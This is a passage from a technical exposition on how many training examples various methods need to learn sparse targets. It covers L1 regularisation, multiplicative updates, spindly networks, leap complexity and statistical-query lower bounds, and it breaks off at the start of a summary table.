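where poly stands for some polynomial in the listed quantities. The proof uses covering numbers, which count how many noticeably different predictors a constraint allows. The labels do not have to follow a logistic model with weights w*, because the theorem only compares the learner with w*. It also extends to other models, including linear least squares. Since the polynomial is unspecified, the theorem gives the growth with d but no usable sample size.

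In the same paper's experiments, Ng drew Gaussian inputs and sampled labels from a logistic model. He used 100 examples and held out 30% of them to choose the penalty's strength. In the first experiment, one input had weight 10 and the others 0, so the best possible classifier would err on about 5.5% of examples. As the number of inputs rose to 1,000, the error stayed very low with an L1 penalty but quickly approached 50%, the error rate of guessing, with an L2 penalty.

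The L1 penalty was also clearly better at high d both when three inputs had equal weights and when the weights halved from each input to the next. Runs with 200 examples showed the same pattern. Poor tuning does not explain the difference, because choosing the penalty on the test data gave very similar results.

### Multiplicative updates

Gradient descent adds a correction to each weight, while a multiplicative update multiplies each weight by a factor. Winnow (Littlestone, 1988) is an early algorithm that uses multiplicative updates, for inputs and labels that are 0 or 1. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when at least one of k relevant inputs is 1. All weights start at 1, and the learner predicts 1 if the weights of the active inputs (those equal to 1) add up to at least d. If it wrongly predicts 0, it doubles the weights of the active inputs, and if it wrongly predicts 1, it sets them to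 zero.

A short counting argument limits the number of mistakes:

1. Each wrong prediction of 0 doubles at least one relevant weight, because at least one relevant input is active when the label is 1.
2. A relevant weight never becomes zero, because all the relevant inputs are inactive when the label is 0.
3. A relevant weight that reaches d is enough on its own for a prediction of 1, so it can double at most log₂ d times, rounded up. The learner therefore wrongly predicts 0 at most k log₂ d times.
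4. Each wrong 0 adds less than d to the total weight, and each wrong 1 removes at least d. The total starts at d and cannot become negative, so there is at most one more wrong 1 than there are wrong 0s.

Winnow thus makes at most 2k log₂ d + 1 mistakes on any sequence of examples. With three relevant inputs, the limit is 61 mistakes for 1,024 inputs and 121 for about a million. By contrast, an adversary can force the perceptron, or any similar additive method, to make on the order of d mistakes, according to a 1995 result by Kivinen and colleagues that Ng cites.

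Kivinen and Warmuth extended the idea to real-valued problems in the 1990s with the exponentiated gradient method (EG). It multiplies each weight by e^(−ηg), where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A two-sided version allows negative weights by keeping two positive numbers per input and using their difference as the weight.

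Warmuth and colleagues showed that a single large step of two-sided EG can solve the noisy regression problem. After that step, the positive number for input i is proportional to e^(2η(w*ᵢ + ζᵢ)), where w*ᵢ is the true weight and ζᵢ is the noise term. If every noise term is below 1/4 in absolute value, the exponent is at least 1.5η for the relevant input and at most 0.5η for the others, so a large η puts almost all the weight on the relevant input. The expected excess risk is at most 8d·e^(−n/(32σ²)), plus a term that vanishes as η grows. With d = n = 1,024 and σ = 1, the first term is about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with a lower bound of 0.5 on the risk of rotation-invariant learners.

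This result relies on extra information. The rescaling forces the absolute weights to add up to 1 at most, and the true weights happen to add up to exactly 1. Warmuth and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on a version without rescaling. Its two numbers per input both start at β, and their product stays at β² throughout training, so their sum is √(w² + 4β²), where w is their difference. Replacing e^x with its approximation 1 + x gives the update

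w ← w − η√(w² + 4β²)·g.

This is gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight. The effective step size is about 2βη for a weight near zero and about η for a weight near 1. With β = 1/2,048, the larger weight moves about 1,000 times as fast for the same gradient.

### How a spindly network produces the same effect

A spindly network reaches nearly the same rule through ordinary gradient descent. It replaces each weight w of a linear model with a product u·v and trains u and v. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w, and let the steps be so small that training is continuous in time (gradient flow). The chain rule gives

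du/dt = −v·g and dv/dt = −u·g.

By the product rule, the weight itself then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −(u² + v²)·g.

The difference u² − v² has the derivative −2uvg + 2uvg = 0, so it never changes. If u and v both start at the same small positive value, they stay equal. Then w = u² and u² + v² = 2w, which gives

dw/dt = −2w·g.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its size. Dividing both sides by w shows that the gradient changes the logarithm of the weight at a steady rate, which is a multiplicative update in continuous time. Ghosh and colleagues omit the 2 from the equation, which only changes the unit of time.

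A weight that starts positive under this rule can never become negative. Warmuth and colleagues avoid this restriction by starting with u = √(2/d) and v = 0. The weight then starts at zero and changes at the rate −2√(w² + 1/d²)·g, so it can take either sign. Except for the unit of time, this is the continuous form of their multiplicative update with β = 1/(2d).

In the orthogonal regression problem, taking half the average squared error as the loss makes the gradient w − w^LS. From equal starting values of u and v, the weight follows

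dw/dt = 2w(w^LS − w),

which has an S-shaped solution. Suppose that d = 1,024, n = 8,192 and σ = 1, and that all weights start at 1/1,024. The relevant weight has a least-squares value of 1. An irrelevant weight with an unusually large noise term, three standard deviations from zero, has a least-squares value of 0.033. The table compares their paths with gradient flow on a plain linear model that starts from zero.

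| Time | Relevant weight, spindly | Irrelevant weight, spindly | Relevant weight, plain | Irrelevant weight, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0011 | 0.86 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.0013 | 0.98 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 0.033 |

In the plain model, at every moment, the relevant and irrelevant weights have covered the same fraction of the distance to their least-squares values, so the model learns the noise as fast as the signal. In the spindly network, the relevant weight at first grows like e^(2t) and an irrelevant one only like e^(0.066t). At time 6, the irrelevant weights are still close to their starting values, and the total excess risk is about 0.001, compared with a lower bound of 0.11 for rotation-invariant learners with the same number of examples.

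### The two bounds compared

Warmuth and colleagues proved an upper bound for the multiplicative update without rescaling. It assumes that d ≥ 4, that √d is an integer, and that m ≥ 8σ² ln(2d/δ). Training starts from zero weights with β = 1/(2d) and η = 1/4, and stops after 4√d steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most

10σ² ln(2d/δ)/(md) + 9e^(−(8/3)√d + 2 ln d).

For d = 1,024, σ = 1, m = 128 and δ = 0.001, training takes 128 steps. The second term is negligible, and the bound is about 0.0011, about one-seventh of the 0.0077 for rotation-invariant learners.

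The upper bound holds with probability 0.999 over the noise, while the lower bound applies to the average over training sets, so an invariant learner might do better than 0.0077 on a lucky one. In practice, the variation between training sets makes little difference at this size. The excess risk of least squares is a sum of 1,024 independent squared noise terms, with a mean of 0.0078 and a standard deviation of 0.0003.

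A more serious problem is an error in the constants of the 2024 proof. The proof bounds the noise terms by σ√(ln(2d/δ)/(md)), but the Gaussian tail bound requires an extra factor of 2 inside the square root, as in the formula for γ above. With that correction, the 10 in the theorem becomes 20 and the condition becomes m ≥ 16σ² ln(2d/δ). In the example, m must then be at least 233, so the corrected theorem does not cover m = 128. At m = 256, the corrected theorem gives 0.0011, compared with a lower bound of 0.0039, so the gap is a factor of 3.5 instead of 7. The correction does not change the growth with d and n.

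The actual gap is much larger than either factor. In the 128 steps, an irrelevant weight with typical noise covers only about 6% of the distance to its least-squares value. Adding up the errors for m = 128 gives an excess risk of about 0.00004, roughly 200 times smaller than the lower bound for invariant learners. In simulations by Warmuth and colleagues with 1,024 inputs, the methods that are not rotation-invariant also did far better than the theorem guarantees.

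The same paper proves nearly the same bound for the spindly network, with a constant of 33/4 in place of 10 and the same error in the noise limit. It also covers priming, which Warmuth and Amid proposed in 2023. Priming runs least squares, multiplies each input by its estimated weight, then fits the rescaled inputs with an L2 penalty of strength λ. In the orthogonal problem, this multiplies each least-squares weight w by w²/(w² + λ). With λ = 0.001, a weight of 1 keeps 99.9% of its value and a weight of 0.003 keeps less than 1%. Least squares and the L2 penalty are both rotation-invariant, so the bias towards sparsity comes entirely from the rescaling between them.

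All these upper bounds assume orthogonal inputs. For arbitrary bounded inputs, Warmuth and colleagues note that standard arguments give an online version of EG a slower rate of order √(log d/n), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. They also note that *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaskevicius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) gives the faster rate for essentially the same spindly network under a weaker condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of input columns to be nearly orthogonal. Random Gaussian inputs satisfy it with high probability even when n is much smaller than d.

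### Sparse logistic regression

For classification with sampled labels, Ghosh and colleagues state that a spindly network with early stopping has an excess risk of order k log d/n, compared with at least order d/n for rotation-invariant learners. The logistic loss makes the analysis harder because the gradient for each weight depends on all the other weights. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, however, that dependence reduces to a single number. The expected gradient for weight i is

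a(w)·wᵢ − a*·w*ᵢ,

where a(w) is the average slope of the logistic curve at the model's scores and a* is the average slope at the true scores. A relevant weight at first grows exponentially at a rate of about a*w*ᵢ. An irrelevant weight grows only because of sampling noise, at a rate of at most 4√(ln(2d/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ.

Their theorem covers a range of stopping times around log d/(2a*w_min), where w_min is the smallest nonzero true weight. It states that

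‖w − w*‖² ≤ ε²‖w*‖² + 16k ln(2d/δ)/(n(a*w_min)²) + c/d^q,

with ε = 1 − 4a*, a constant c, and an exponent q between 3/4 and 1. The excess risk is at most one eighth of this squared distance.

As printed, this bound does not imply the stated rate, because only the middle term shrinks as n grows. The last term depends on d but not on n. When w* has length 1, a* is about 0.207 and ε is about 0.17, so the first term is about 0.03 for any number of examples. The resulting upper bound on the excess risk never falls below about 0.004.

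The first leftover term seems to come from the proof and the second from the starting values, so neither is evidence that the network stops improving. The proof uses only the fact that a(w) lies between a* and 1/4, which guarantees that the relevant weights reach about 83% of their true values. A sharper analysis would have to track a(w) as it approaches a*. The second term reflects the starting value of 1/d for each weight, and smaller starting values should reduce it.

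The middle term also depends more strongly on k than the stated rate suggests. If w* has length 1 and k nonzero entries, its smallest nonzero entry has magnitude at most 1/√k. The term is therefore at least 16k² ln(2d/δ)/(n·a*²), which grows with k² instead of k. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a*w_min stays constant, which requires k to stay bounded if the target has fixed length.

Their experiments also support the advantage of the spindly network. With d = 50, k = 5 and 1,000 training examples, it reached a lower validation error than ordinary logistic regression when both used early stopping. Its irrelevant weights stayed small while the relevant ones grew. In a second experiment, averaged over ten datasets for each value of d, the excess risk of both methods grew with d in line with the stated rates. These runs are far outside the theorem's conditions, which for d = 50 and k = 5 would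 require more than 200,000 examples at 95% confidence.

### Early stopping and small starting weights

When n exceeds d, an L1 penalty moves the minimum of the loss towards sparse solutions, so training can run until it converges. Multiplicative updates, by contrast, minimise the same loss as least squares and, if they allow weights of both signs, eventually reach the same noisy solution. Their advantage therefore exists only before convergence. Warmuth and colleagues plotted the paths of these updates and found that they passed very close to the sparse target before turning away to fit the noise. In practice, one has to use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

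The starting size of the weights controls how long the useful period lasts. In the example with 8,192 training examples, the relevant weight reached half its final value at time 3.5 and the irrelevant one at time 53. If all weights start at one millionth instead of 1/1,024, these times become 6.9 and 158. The relevant weight takes about twice as long, but the gap becomes about three times as large. If all weights start at 0.5, the 1,023 irrelevant weights have to shrink first. They shrink at a rate proportional to the square of their size, so they take until about time 500 to reach 0.001, and by then the noise has had time to grow.

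Starting from u = √(2/d) and v = 0 avoids this problem, because the weights themselves begin at zero. A large starting value of u is still harmful, since u² + v² then hardly changes during training and all weights move at nearly the same speed, as in a plain linear model.

Even with a good start, early stopping works only if the relevant weights are clearly larger than the noise. In the same example, a relevant weight of 0.05 would grow only about 1.5 times as fast as the irrelevant weight with a least-squares value of 0.033, so no stopping time would separate them well.

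With fewer examples than inputs and no noise, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the starting size also determines which one training reaches. For the two-sided multiplicative update in continuous time, each weight equals 2β·sinh(s), where s is its accumulated negative gradient. For a linear model, the vector of these accumulated gradients is a linear combination of the training inputs. Training therefore reaches the exact fit that minimises the sum of q(wᵢ), where q(0) = 0 and q has derivative arcsinh(w/(2β)).

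For weights much smaller than β, q(w) is about w²/(4β), so training favours the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For weights much larger than β, q(w) is about |w|(ln(|w|/β) − 1). As β shrinks, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for all weights of ordinary size, and q behaves like an L1 penalty.

The change is slow because it depends on the logarithm of β. Compare a fit that has a single weight of 1 with a fit that has 100 weights of 0.02. The single weight has the smaller sum of absolute values (1 versus 2), while the spread-out fit has the smaller sum of squares (0.04 versus 1). With β = 0.01, the total of q is 3.6 for the single weight and 0.9 for the spread-out fit, so training favors the spread-out fit. With β = 0.0001, the totals are 8.2 and 8.6, so training favors the single weight.

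Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analysed this transition in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. In the kernel regime, a network's features barely change during training, so it behaves like a linear method with fixed features. Large starting weights put a spindly network in this regime, and small ones put it in the rich regime, where it favours sparse solutions.

### When the target is not sparse

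These methods also work when the target is only approximately sparse. With orthogonal inputs and the threshold γ, the Lasso's squared error on each weight is at most the smaller of w*ᵢ² and 4γ², if all noise terms are below γ. A weight too small to detect therefore adds at most its own square to the total error. Suppose each weight is half the previous one, as in one of Ng's experiments, and the weight vector has length 1. With γ = 0.015, the bound on the total error is about the same as if only six inputs were relevant, even though every input has some effect.

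A bias towards sparsity is harmful when the target is fully dense. Suppose all 1,024 weights equal 1/32, so that the weight vector again has length 1, and let n = 131,072 and σ = 1. Least squares has an excess risk of 0.0078. The Lasso with γ = 0.015 shrinks every weight by nearly half and has an excess risk of about 0.23. Tuning γ on a validation set would select a much weaker penalty, but this would only reduce the error to about that of least squares.

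A spindly network with equal starting values of 1/1,024 learns half of each weight by time 55, compared with 3.5 for a single weight of 1. Each weight now contains both signal and noise, so stopping early can't separate them.

The advantage depends on having the inputs in coordinates where the target is sparse, since rotation usually makes a sparse target dense. With these values of d, n and σ, neither the Lasso nor a spindly network can have an average excess risk below 0.0077 on the randomly rotated problem used for the lower bound.

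## Theory: gradient training on nonlinear sparse functions

In a sparse linear target, each relevant input correlates with the label on its own, but this isn't always true of nonlinear targets. In the sparse parity y = x₁x₂x₃, where every input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, no single input correlates with y, and neither does any product of inputs except x₁x₂x₃. Elimination checks whole triples, so it can find the right triple among 1,024 inputs with about 38 examples. Gradient descent instead moves each weight according to correlations in the data. At the start of training on this parity, the useful correlations are so weak that detecting them takes around a million examples.

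### Weak correlations at the start of training

Consider a two-layer network whose output is a sum of terms a·σ(w·x), one for each unit. Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function, w holds the unit's incoming weights, and a is its outgoing weight. As long as the output is close to zero, gradient descent on the squared loss moves the weight wᵢ in proportion to

a · E[y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x)],

where E is the average over examples and σ′ is the slope of σ.

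For the parity, y·x₁ equals x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1. The average therefore picks out the part of σ′(w·x) that contains x₂x₃, which is about σ‴(0)·w₂w₃ when σ′ is expanded around zero. Starting weights are typically about 1/√d in size, so the signal for x₁ is of order 1/d. For an irrelevant input such as x₄, y·x₄ is a product of four inputs, and the average is only of order 1/d². The gradient is therefore larger for the relevant weights, but an average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n. The signal exceeds this error only when n reaches order d², which is about a million for d = 1,024. With k inputs in the parity, the signal is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), and the same reasoning gives order d^(k−1) examples.

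Now let y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which depends on the same three inputs. Multiplying y by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The constant term makes the average about σ′(0), which does not shrink as d grows, so the weight on x₁ starts to grow immediately. Multiplying y by x₂ gives x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, whose first term contributes σ″(0)·w₁, which is small until w₁ grows. The signal for x₃ contains the product w₁w₂, so it becomes large last, after both weights have grown.

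A fully connected network still needs order d examples for this second target, not order log d, because the squared random errors in its irrelevant weights add up to about d/n, as in the linear problem.

### Staircases and leaps

Every function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, known as its Fourier–Walsh expansion. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, used this expansion to describe which sparse functions gradient training learns quickly. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared before. The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ both have the property. The parity x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its only product introduces three inputs at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also lacks the property, because x₃x₄ introduces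 two.

Their theorem concerns two-layer networks that see each example once, in the mean-field regime, where a very wide network's training closely follows an equation for the distribution of its units. It shows that such networks can learn a fixed sparse function with order d examples only if the function has the merged-staircase property. The proof compares training with a simplified process that does not involve d. The first-layer weights start at zero in this process, because initial weights of size 1/√d vanish as d grows. For the parity x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on w₁ is zero when w₂ = w₃ = 0, and likewise for w₂ and w₃, so none of the three weights ever moves.

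The property is also nearly sufficient. Some functions that have it are so symmetric that training still gets stuck, but these require special values of the coefficients, which randomly chosen coefficients take with probability 0.

A second paper, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), extended the classification to functions without the merged-staircase property. The leap complexity of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any of its products introduces, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the best order introduces one input, then two, then four, so the leap is 4. Merged-staircase functions have a leap of 1, and a parity of k inputs has a leap of k.

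They conjecture that a network trained on a fresh example at each step needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, and therefore as many examples, to learn a function of leap L. This ignores logarithmic factors and excludes functions with exceptional coefficients. A parity of six inputs would take order d⁵ steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 1,024. Adding the product of the first three inputs to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the number of steps to order d², about a million. The easier product helps the network find the first three inputs, after which the other three are as hard to find as an ordinary three-input parity.

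The proof covers the conjecture only for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with extra projection steps. It shows that if the leaps increase in size, the loss stays on a plateau until the network learns the next group of inputs, then drops. A simulation with 100 inputs and ordinary training showed the same sequence of plateaus for a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

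### Lower bounds from statistical queries

A different training procedure might find a parity with fewer examples, but statistical-query lower bounds limit a large class of procedures at once. In the statistical-query model, the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function q(x, y) and receives its average with an error of up to τ, which may be chosen adversarially. Correlational queries are restricted to averages of y·q(x). Gradients of the squared loss have this form, apart from terms that do not involve the label.

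For parities, a short argument gives the bound. The products of different triples of inputs are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance 1. If the average of q² is at most 1, the squared correlations of q with all the triples therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² triples can have a correlation above τ. An answer of zero is acceptable for all the others. If every answer is zero, each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. Setting τ to 1/√n, the usual size of sampling error, gives

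number of queries × n ≥ C(d,k), approximately.

One gradient step provides d queries per unit, one for each incoming weight. With 1,024 inputs, there are 178 million triples, and a network trained on 1,000 examples would need about 174 units to cover them all in a single step. If the first gradient contains no detectable signal, more steps do not help, because the first-layer weights do not move and the next step repeats the same queries.

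Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) developed this trade-off for parities in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. They replaced the number of units with an effective width, which counts how many different functions are needed to approximate what the units compute. Under their assumptions, the number of examples multiplied by the effective width must reach about d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Once the relevant inputs are known, a network with order k units can represent the parity whatever the value of d. The extra width therefore helps the network find the inputs but is unnecessary afterwards. However, a network whose effective width exceeds the number of examples may be able to fit the examples without finding the inputs.

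These bounds are strong evidence about gradient training, but they do not apply to it directly, because the proofs allow worst-case errors while sampling errors are random. Vural and Erdogdu (2024), in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions*, mention this gap and note that researchers still use the correlational bounds as a benchmark. Methods that use individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination on noise-free parities, can also beat the bounds.

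### Two exponents for Gaussian inputs

For Gaussian inputs, most of the theory concerns single-index models, in which the label is y = g(t), where t = w*·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and w* is an unknown unit vector. The Hermite polynomials t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t, t⁴ − 6t² + 3 and so on take the place of the products. They are uncorrelated with each other when t is a standard Gaussian. The information exponent q* is the degree of the first polynomial in this series that correlates with g(t).

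A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with w*. The gradient's signal is proportional to this overlap raised to the power q* − 1, so the signal is very weak when q* is large. Training on fresh examples requires on the order of d^max(q*−1, 1) examples, while the lower bound for correlational queries is of order d^(q*/2). Other work closed this gap by smoothing the loss, which means averaging the loss over nearby weights.

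A learner can do better by transforming the label before looking for correlations. For example, the label y = g(t) = t³ − 3t has information exponent 3 because it is uncorrelated with both t and t² − 1. But y exceeds 2 exactly when t exceeds 2, so the transformed label "y is greater than 2" does correlate with t. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent s* as the lowest degree that correlates with some transformation of the label. It proves that statistical-query methods need order d^(s*/2) examples, although order d examples contain enough information to find the direction. It proves the same bound for low-degree polynomial algorithms, another broad class of efficient methods.

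| g(t) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Training on fresh examples | Statistical-query lower bound, or d if larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| t²e^(−t²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The generative exponent of a polynomial is never above 2, and it equals 2 only for even polynomials, where the label contains no information about the sign of t. The last function in the table has an exponent above 2 and needs on the order of d² examples. For d = 1,024, that is about a million, compared with about a thousand that would be enough in principle. Damian and colleagues also constructed smooth functions with arbitrarily high generative exponents. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that, even when the exponent is favourable, high noise can produce large gaps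 between the number of examples that is enough in principle and the number that efficient algorithms need.

### What reusing examples changes

Ordinary gradient descent can transform the label without changing the loss function if it takes two steps on the same batch. The first step on an example (x, y) adds a multiple of y·σ′(w·x)·x to the weights. At the second step, the weighted sum for that example has moved from w·x to w·x + c·y·σ′(w·x) for some number c. The second gradient therefore contains y·σ′(w·x + c·y·σ′(w·x)), which includes powers of y such as y² and y³. If the second step used a fresh example, the weights would have moved because of a different label, and these powers would not appear.

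Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain this mechanism in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?* and credit earlier work with proving that it reduces the number of examples needed to learn polynomials to about d. For t⁴ − 6t² + 3, the number falls from about d³ to about d. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that training that reuses its examples needs at least order d^max(L/2, 1) of them, where L is the leap. This polynomial has a leap of 4, so the conjecture implied order d². The later proof that about d examples are enough shows that the conjecture was too pessimistic for Gaussian inputs.

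Transforming the label does not help with parities. Every function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so no transformation can create a new correlation.

For generative exponents above 2, Chen and colleagues designed a training method that needs about d^(s*/2) examples, matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At each step it adds random noise to the weights many times, averages the resulting gradients, and uses a loss and an activation function chosen for the known value of s*. The method is a form of gradient training, but it differs considerably from how people usually train networks.

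### The kernel regime

All the costs so far assume that training changes the first layer. In the kernel regime it barely does, so the rank argument for fixed feature maps extends to parities. The learned predictor lies in an n-dimensional space set by the training inputs, and such a space can contain at most n units of the total squared length of the C(d,k) parities. Averaged over all possible targets, the squared loss is therefore at least

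1 − n/C(d,k).

For triples among 1,024 inputs, an average loss of 0.5 takes at least 89 million examples.

A staircase does not make the problem easier for a kernel method. Abbe and colleagues proved that any linear method on fixed features needs order d³ examples for both x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. More generally, such methods need order dᵏ examples for a target of degree k. Feature learning needs only order d examples for the staircase, because learning x₁ helps the network find x₂. The gap widens for longer staircases. If the number of steps grows slowly enough with d, the number of examples needed stays polynomial in d for gradient training but grows faster than any polynomial for every linear method.

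### Ordinary training on XOR

Many of these results rely on unusual training procedures, such as training one layer at a time. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a much more standard setup. The inputs are d independent ±1 values, and the label is the XOR of two of them, y = −x₁x₂. SGD trains both layers of a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, w·x), together on the logistic loss, using fresh examples in each batch. Glasgow proved that, for large enough d, the network learns the target from d(log d)^C examples, where C is a constant. Training in the kernel regime takes on the order of d² examples. The 2023 method of Abbe and colleagues also learns from about d examples, but it has to know the coordinate system.

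The proof divides training into two phases. During the first, the output is close to zero and the units develop almost independently. For a unit with a smooth σ and a positive outgoing weight, the correlation formula implies that the weight w₁ changes in proportion to −w₂ and w₂ in proportion to −w₁, because y·x₁ = −x₂ and y·x₂ = −x₁. If σ″(0) is positive, the difference w₁ − w₂ therefore grows exponentially, taking time of order log d to get from about 1/√d to a noticeable size. Units with a negative outgoing weight grow along w₁ + w₂ instead, and together the two groups can represent XOR.

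In the second phase, units that have aligned with the signal also gain larger outgoing weights, which speeds up the growth of their incoming weights. A small fraction of units can therefore come to dominate the output. Weights in a spindly network grow in a similar way, except that individual inputs compete rather than units that can point in any direction, and the fully connected network remains rotation-invariant.

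Glasgow shows that rotation-invariant algorithms need about d examples to learn XOR, up to logarithmic factors, so ordinary training is already close to the best of them. Eliminating every pair of inputs that contradicts the examples requires far fewer. With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, and after 29 examples about 0.001 wrong pairs remain on average. Feature learning therefore reduces the number of examples in this case from about d² to about d, but not to about log d. The theorem does not give a usable sample size, because the power of log d is unspecified.

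### Sparse hidden directions

In a single-index model, the direction w* may be sparse, with k nonzero entries. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result that a spindly network needs only about k examples if the information exponent is 1. Higher exponents require other methods.

Vural and Erdogdu studied polynomial targets of this kind. Their lower bound for correlational queries is about min(k, √d)^q*. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and q* = 4, the bound is about 10⁴, compared with 10⁸ when the direction is dense. They point out that training from rotationally symmetric starting weights cannot exploit the sparsity, so the larger bound applies to such training in the worst case.

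The smaller bound comes from pruning the network before the main training. The method starts a unit close to each coordinate axis and computes its gradient on the data. In a simplified example, g(t) = t² − 1 and the direction v has √d nonzero entries of equal size. The squared length of the gradient for axis i is about 0.64·vᵢ², plus terms of order 1/d. For d = 10,000, this is about 0.006 for a relevant input and on the order of 0.0001 for an irrelevant one. The method keeps the inputs with the largest gradients, trains the first layer with one large step, and then fits the second layer. As in the linear methods, the bias towards sparsity comes from comparing individual inputs.

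For a single direction, the guarantee holds for polynomials with any information exponent. For several directions, it requires an assumption that implies an information exponent of 2. Both the benchmark and the method are limited to correlations with the untransformed label, which affects the comparison with ordinary networks. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the target is a polynomial, so an unpruned network that reuses its batches needs only about d = 10,000 examples, the same as pruning if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

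Chen and colleagues combined sparsity with label transformations and reduced the sample requirement to about k^s* examples. In the same example, if g(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3, then s* = 2 and k^s* is only 100. Their method starts with one unit on each coordinate axis and perturbs each unit with random k-sparse vectors whose nonzero entries always include the unit's own input. For a relevant input, these vectors share at least one nonzero entry with w*, which gives an overlap of about 1/k, compared with about 1/√d for a dense random vector. With averaging over perturbations, the number of examples needed is roughly the inverse of the overlap raised to the power s*, which is k^s* for the sparse vectors and d^(s*/2) for dense ones. The method then keeps the k largest entries of each averaged gradient and copies the strongest result to all units.

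This result requires Gaussian inputs, a k that grows faster than some small power of d but more slowly than √d, and a method that knows both k and s*. When k exceeds √d, the overlap of 1/k is smaller than 1/√d, and the dense method needs fewer examples. A matching lower bound shows that k^s* is nearly optimal among statistical-query methods for k below about √d. In principle, on the order of k log(d/k) examples contain enough information, or about 69 in the example.

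The logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. The theorem requires on the order of (k log³k)^s*·log d examples per step. For k = 10, d = 10,000 and s* = 2, this formula gives about 137,000, ignoring constant factors, while k^s* alone is 100. The corresponding formula for dense directions gives about 850,000. Sparsity still helps, but these numbers are a poor guide to how many examples a real network would need.

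### Inputs in correlated groups

All these results assume independent inputs. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) considered inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden ±1 variables, N in total, with each group of inputs copying one variable. The label can be any function of the hidden variables, including their parity.

They proved that gradient training of a two-layer network then needs a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d. The training procedure takes one gradient step on the first layer and then trains the second. The theorem assumes that N stays fixed while d grows, that every group contributes a fixed share of the total signal, and that the total signal grows in proportion to d. The number of units in the construction grows as 2^N.

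This does not contradict the lower bounds for rotation-invariant learners, because the inputs are far from rotationally symmetric. Suppose 300 inputs measure each hidden variable, and each input has the wrong sign 20% of the time. The variance along the average of a group is about 109, compared with 0.64 along directions within the group whose weights sum to zero. A rotation-invariant learner can therefore find the few important directions from the variances alone. A majority vote within a group then recovers the hidden variable with error probability below 10⁻²³.

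The advantage depends on having many informative copies. In a version with equal groups, the batch size grows as log²d/(1 − 2p)², where p is the probability that an input has the wrong sign. This can become nearly linear in d as p approaches one half. The theorem does not cover a table with three useful columns and a thousand irrelevant ones, because the total signal is too small.

Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained networks to identify three types of blood cell from gene activity. The accuracy curves for 200 or more genes were nearly the same, as the theory predicts. However, the test is easy because the three types are well separated and the researchers had chosen the most variable genes first.

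### Guarantees for an ideal minimiser

Some published sample sizes for neural networks apply to whichever allowed network has the lowest training loss, without showing that gradient training or any other method can find it. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for functions built from smaller functions that each have few inputs. The bound holds for networks of any width above a minimum, if a product of the weight matrices' norms stays within a limit. The rate at which the error falls depends on how many inputs the smaller functions have, not on d.

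Gradient training distinguishes x₁x₂x₃ from x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but such a guarantee cannot, because both functions are simple to represent. Similarly, before Glasgow's proof for XOR, other researchers had shown that about d examples were enough for the best two-layer network, but finding that network was computationally infeasible.

The rates can also be slow. For a function of three weighted sums that changes at a bounded rate, Huang and colleagues' bound on the excess risk falls as n^(−1/29), so halving the bound takes more than 500 million times as many examples. The best possible rate for such functions of three known inputs is n^(−2/5), at which halving the risk takes about six times as many. Huang and colleagues state that their bound may not be optimal.

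### Examples needed and examples proved sufficient

The table lists the targets for which a proof covers a specific gradient training method. All entries omit constant factors, and the third column also omits logarithmic factors except in the last row. "Dense" and "k-sparse" describe the direction of the weighted sum, and the k-sparse rows assume k < √d.

| Target | Needed in principle | Proved sufficient | Training method |
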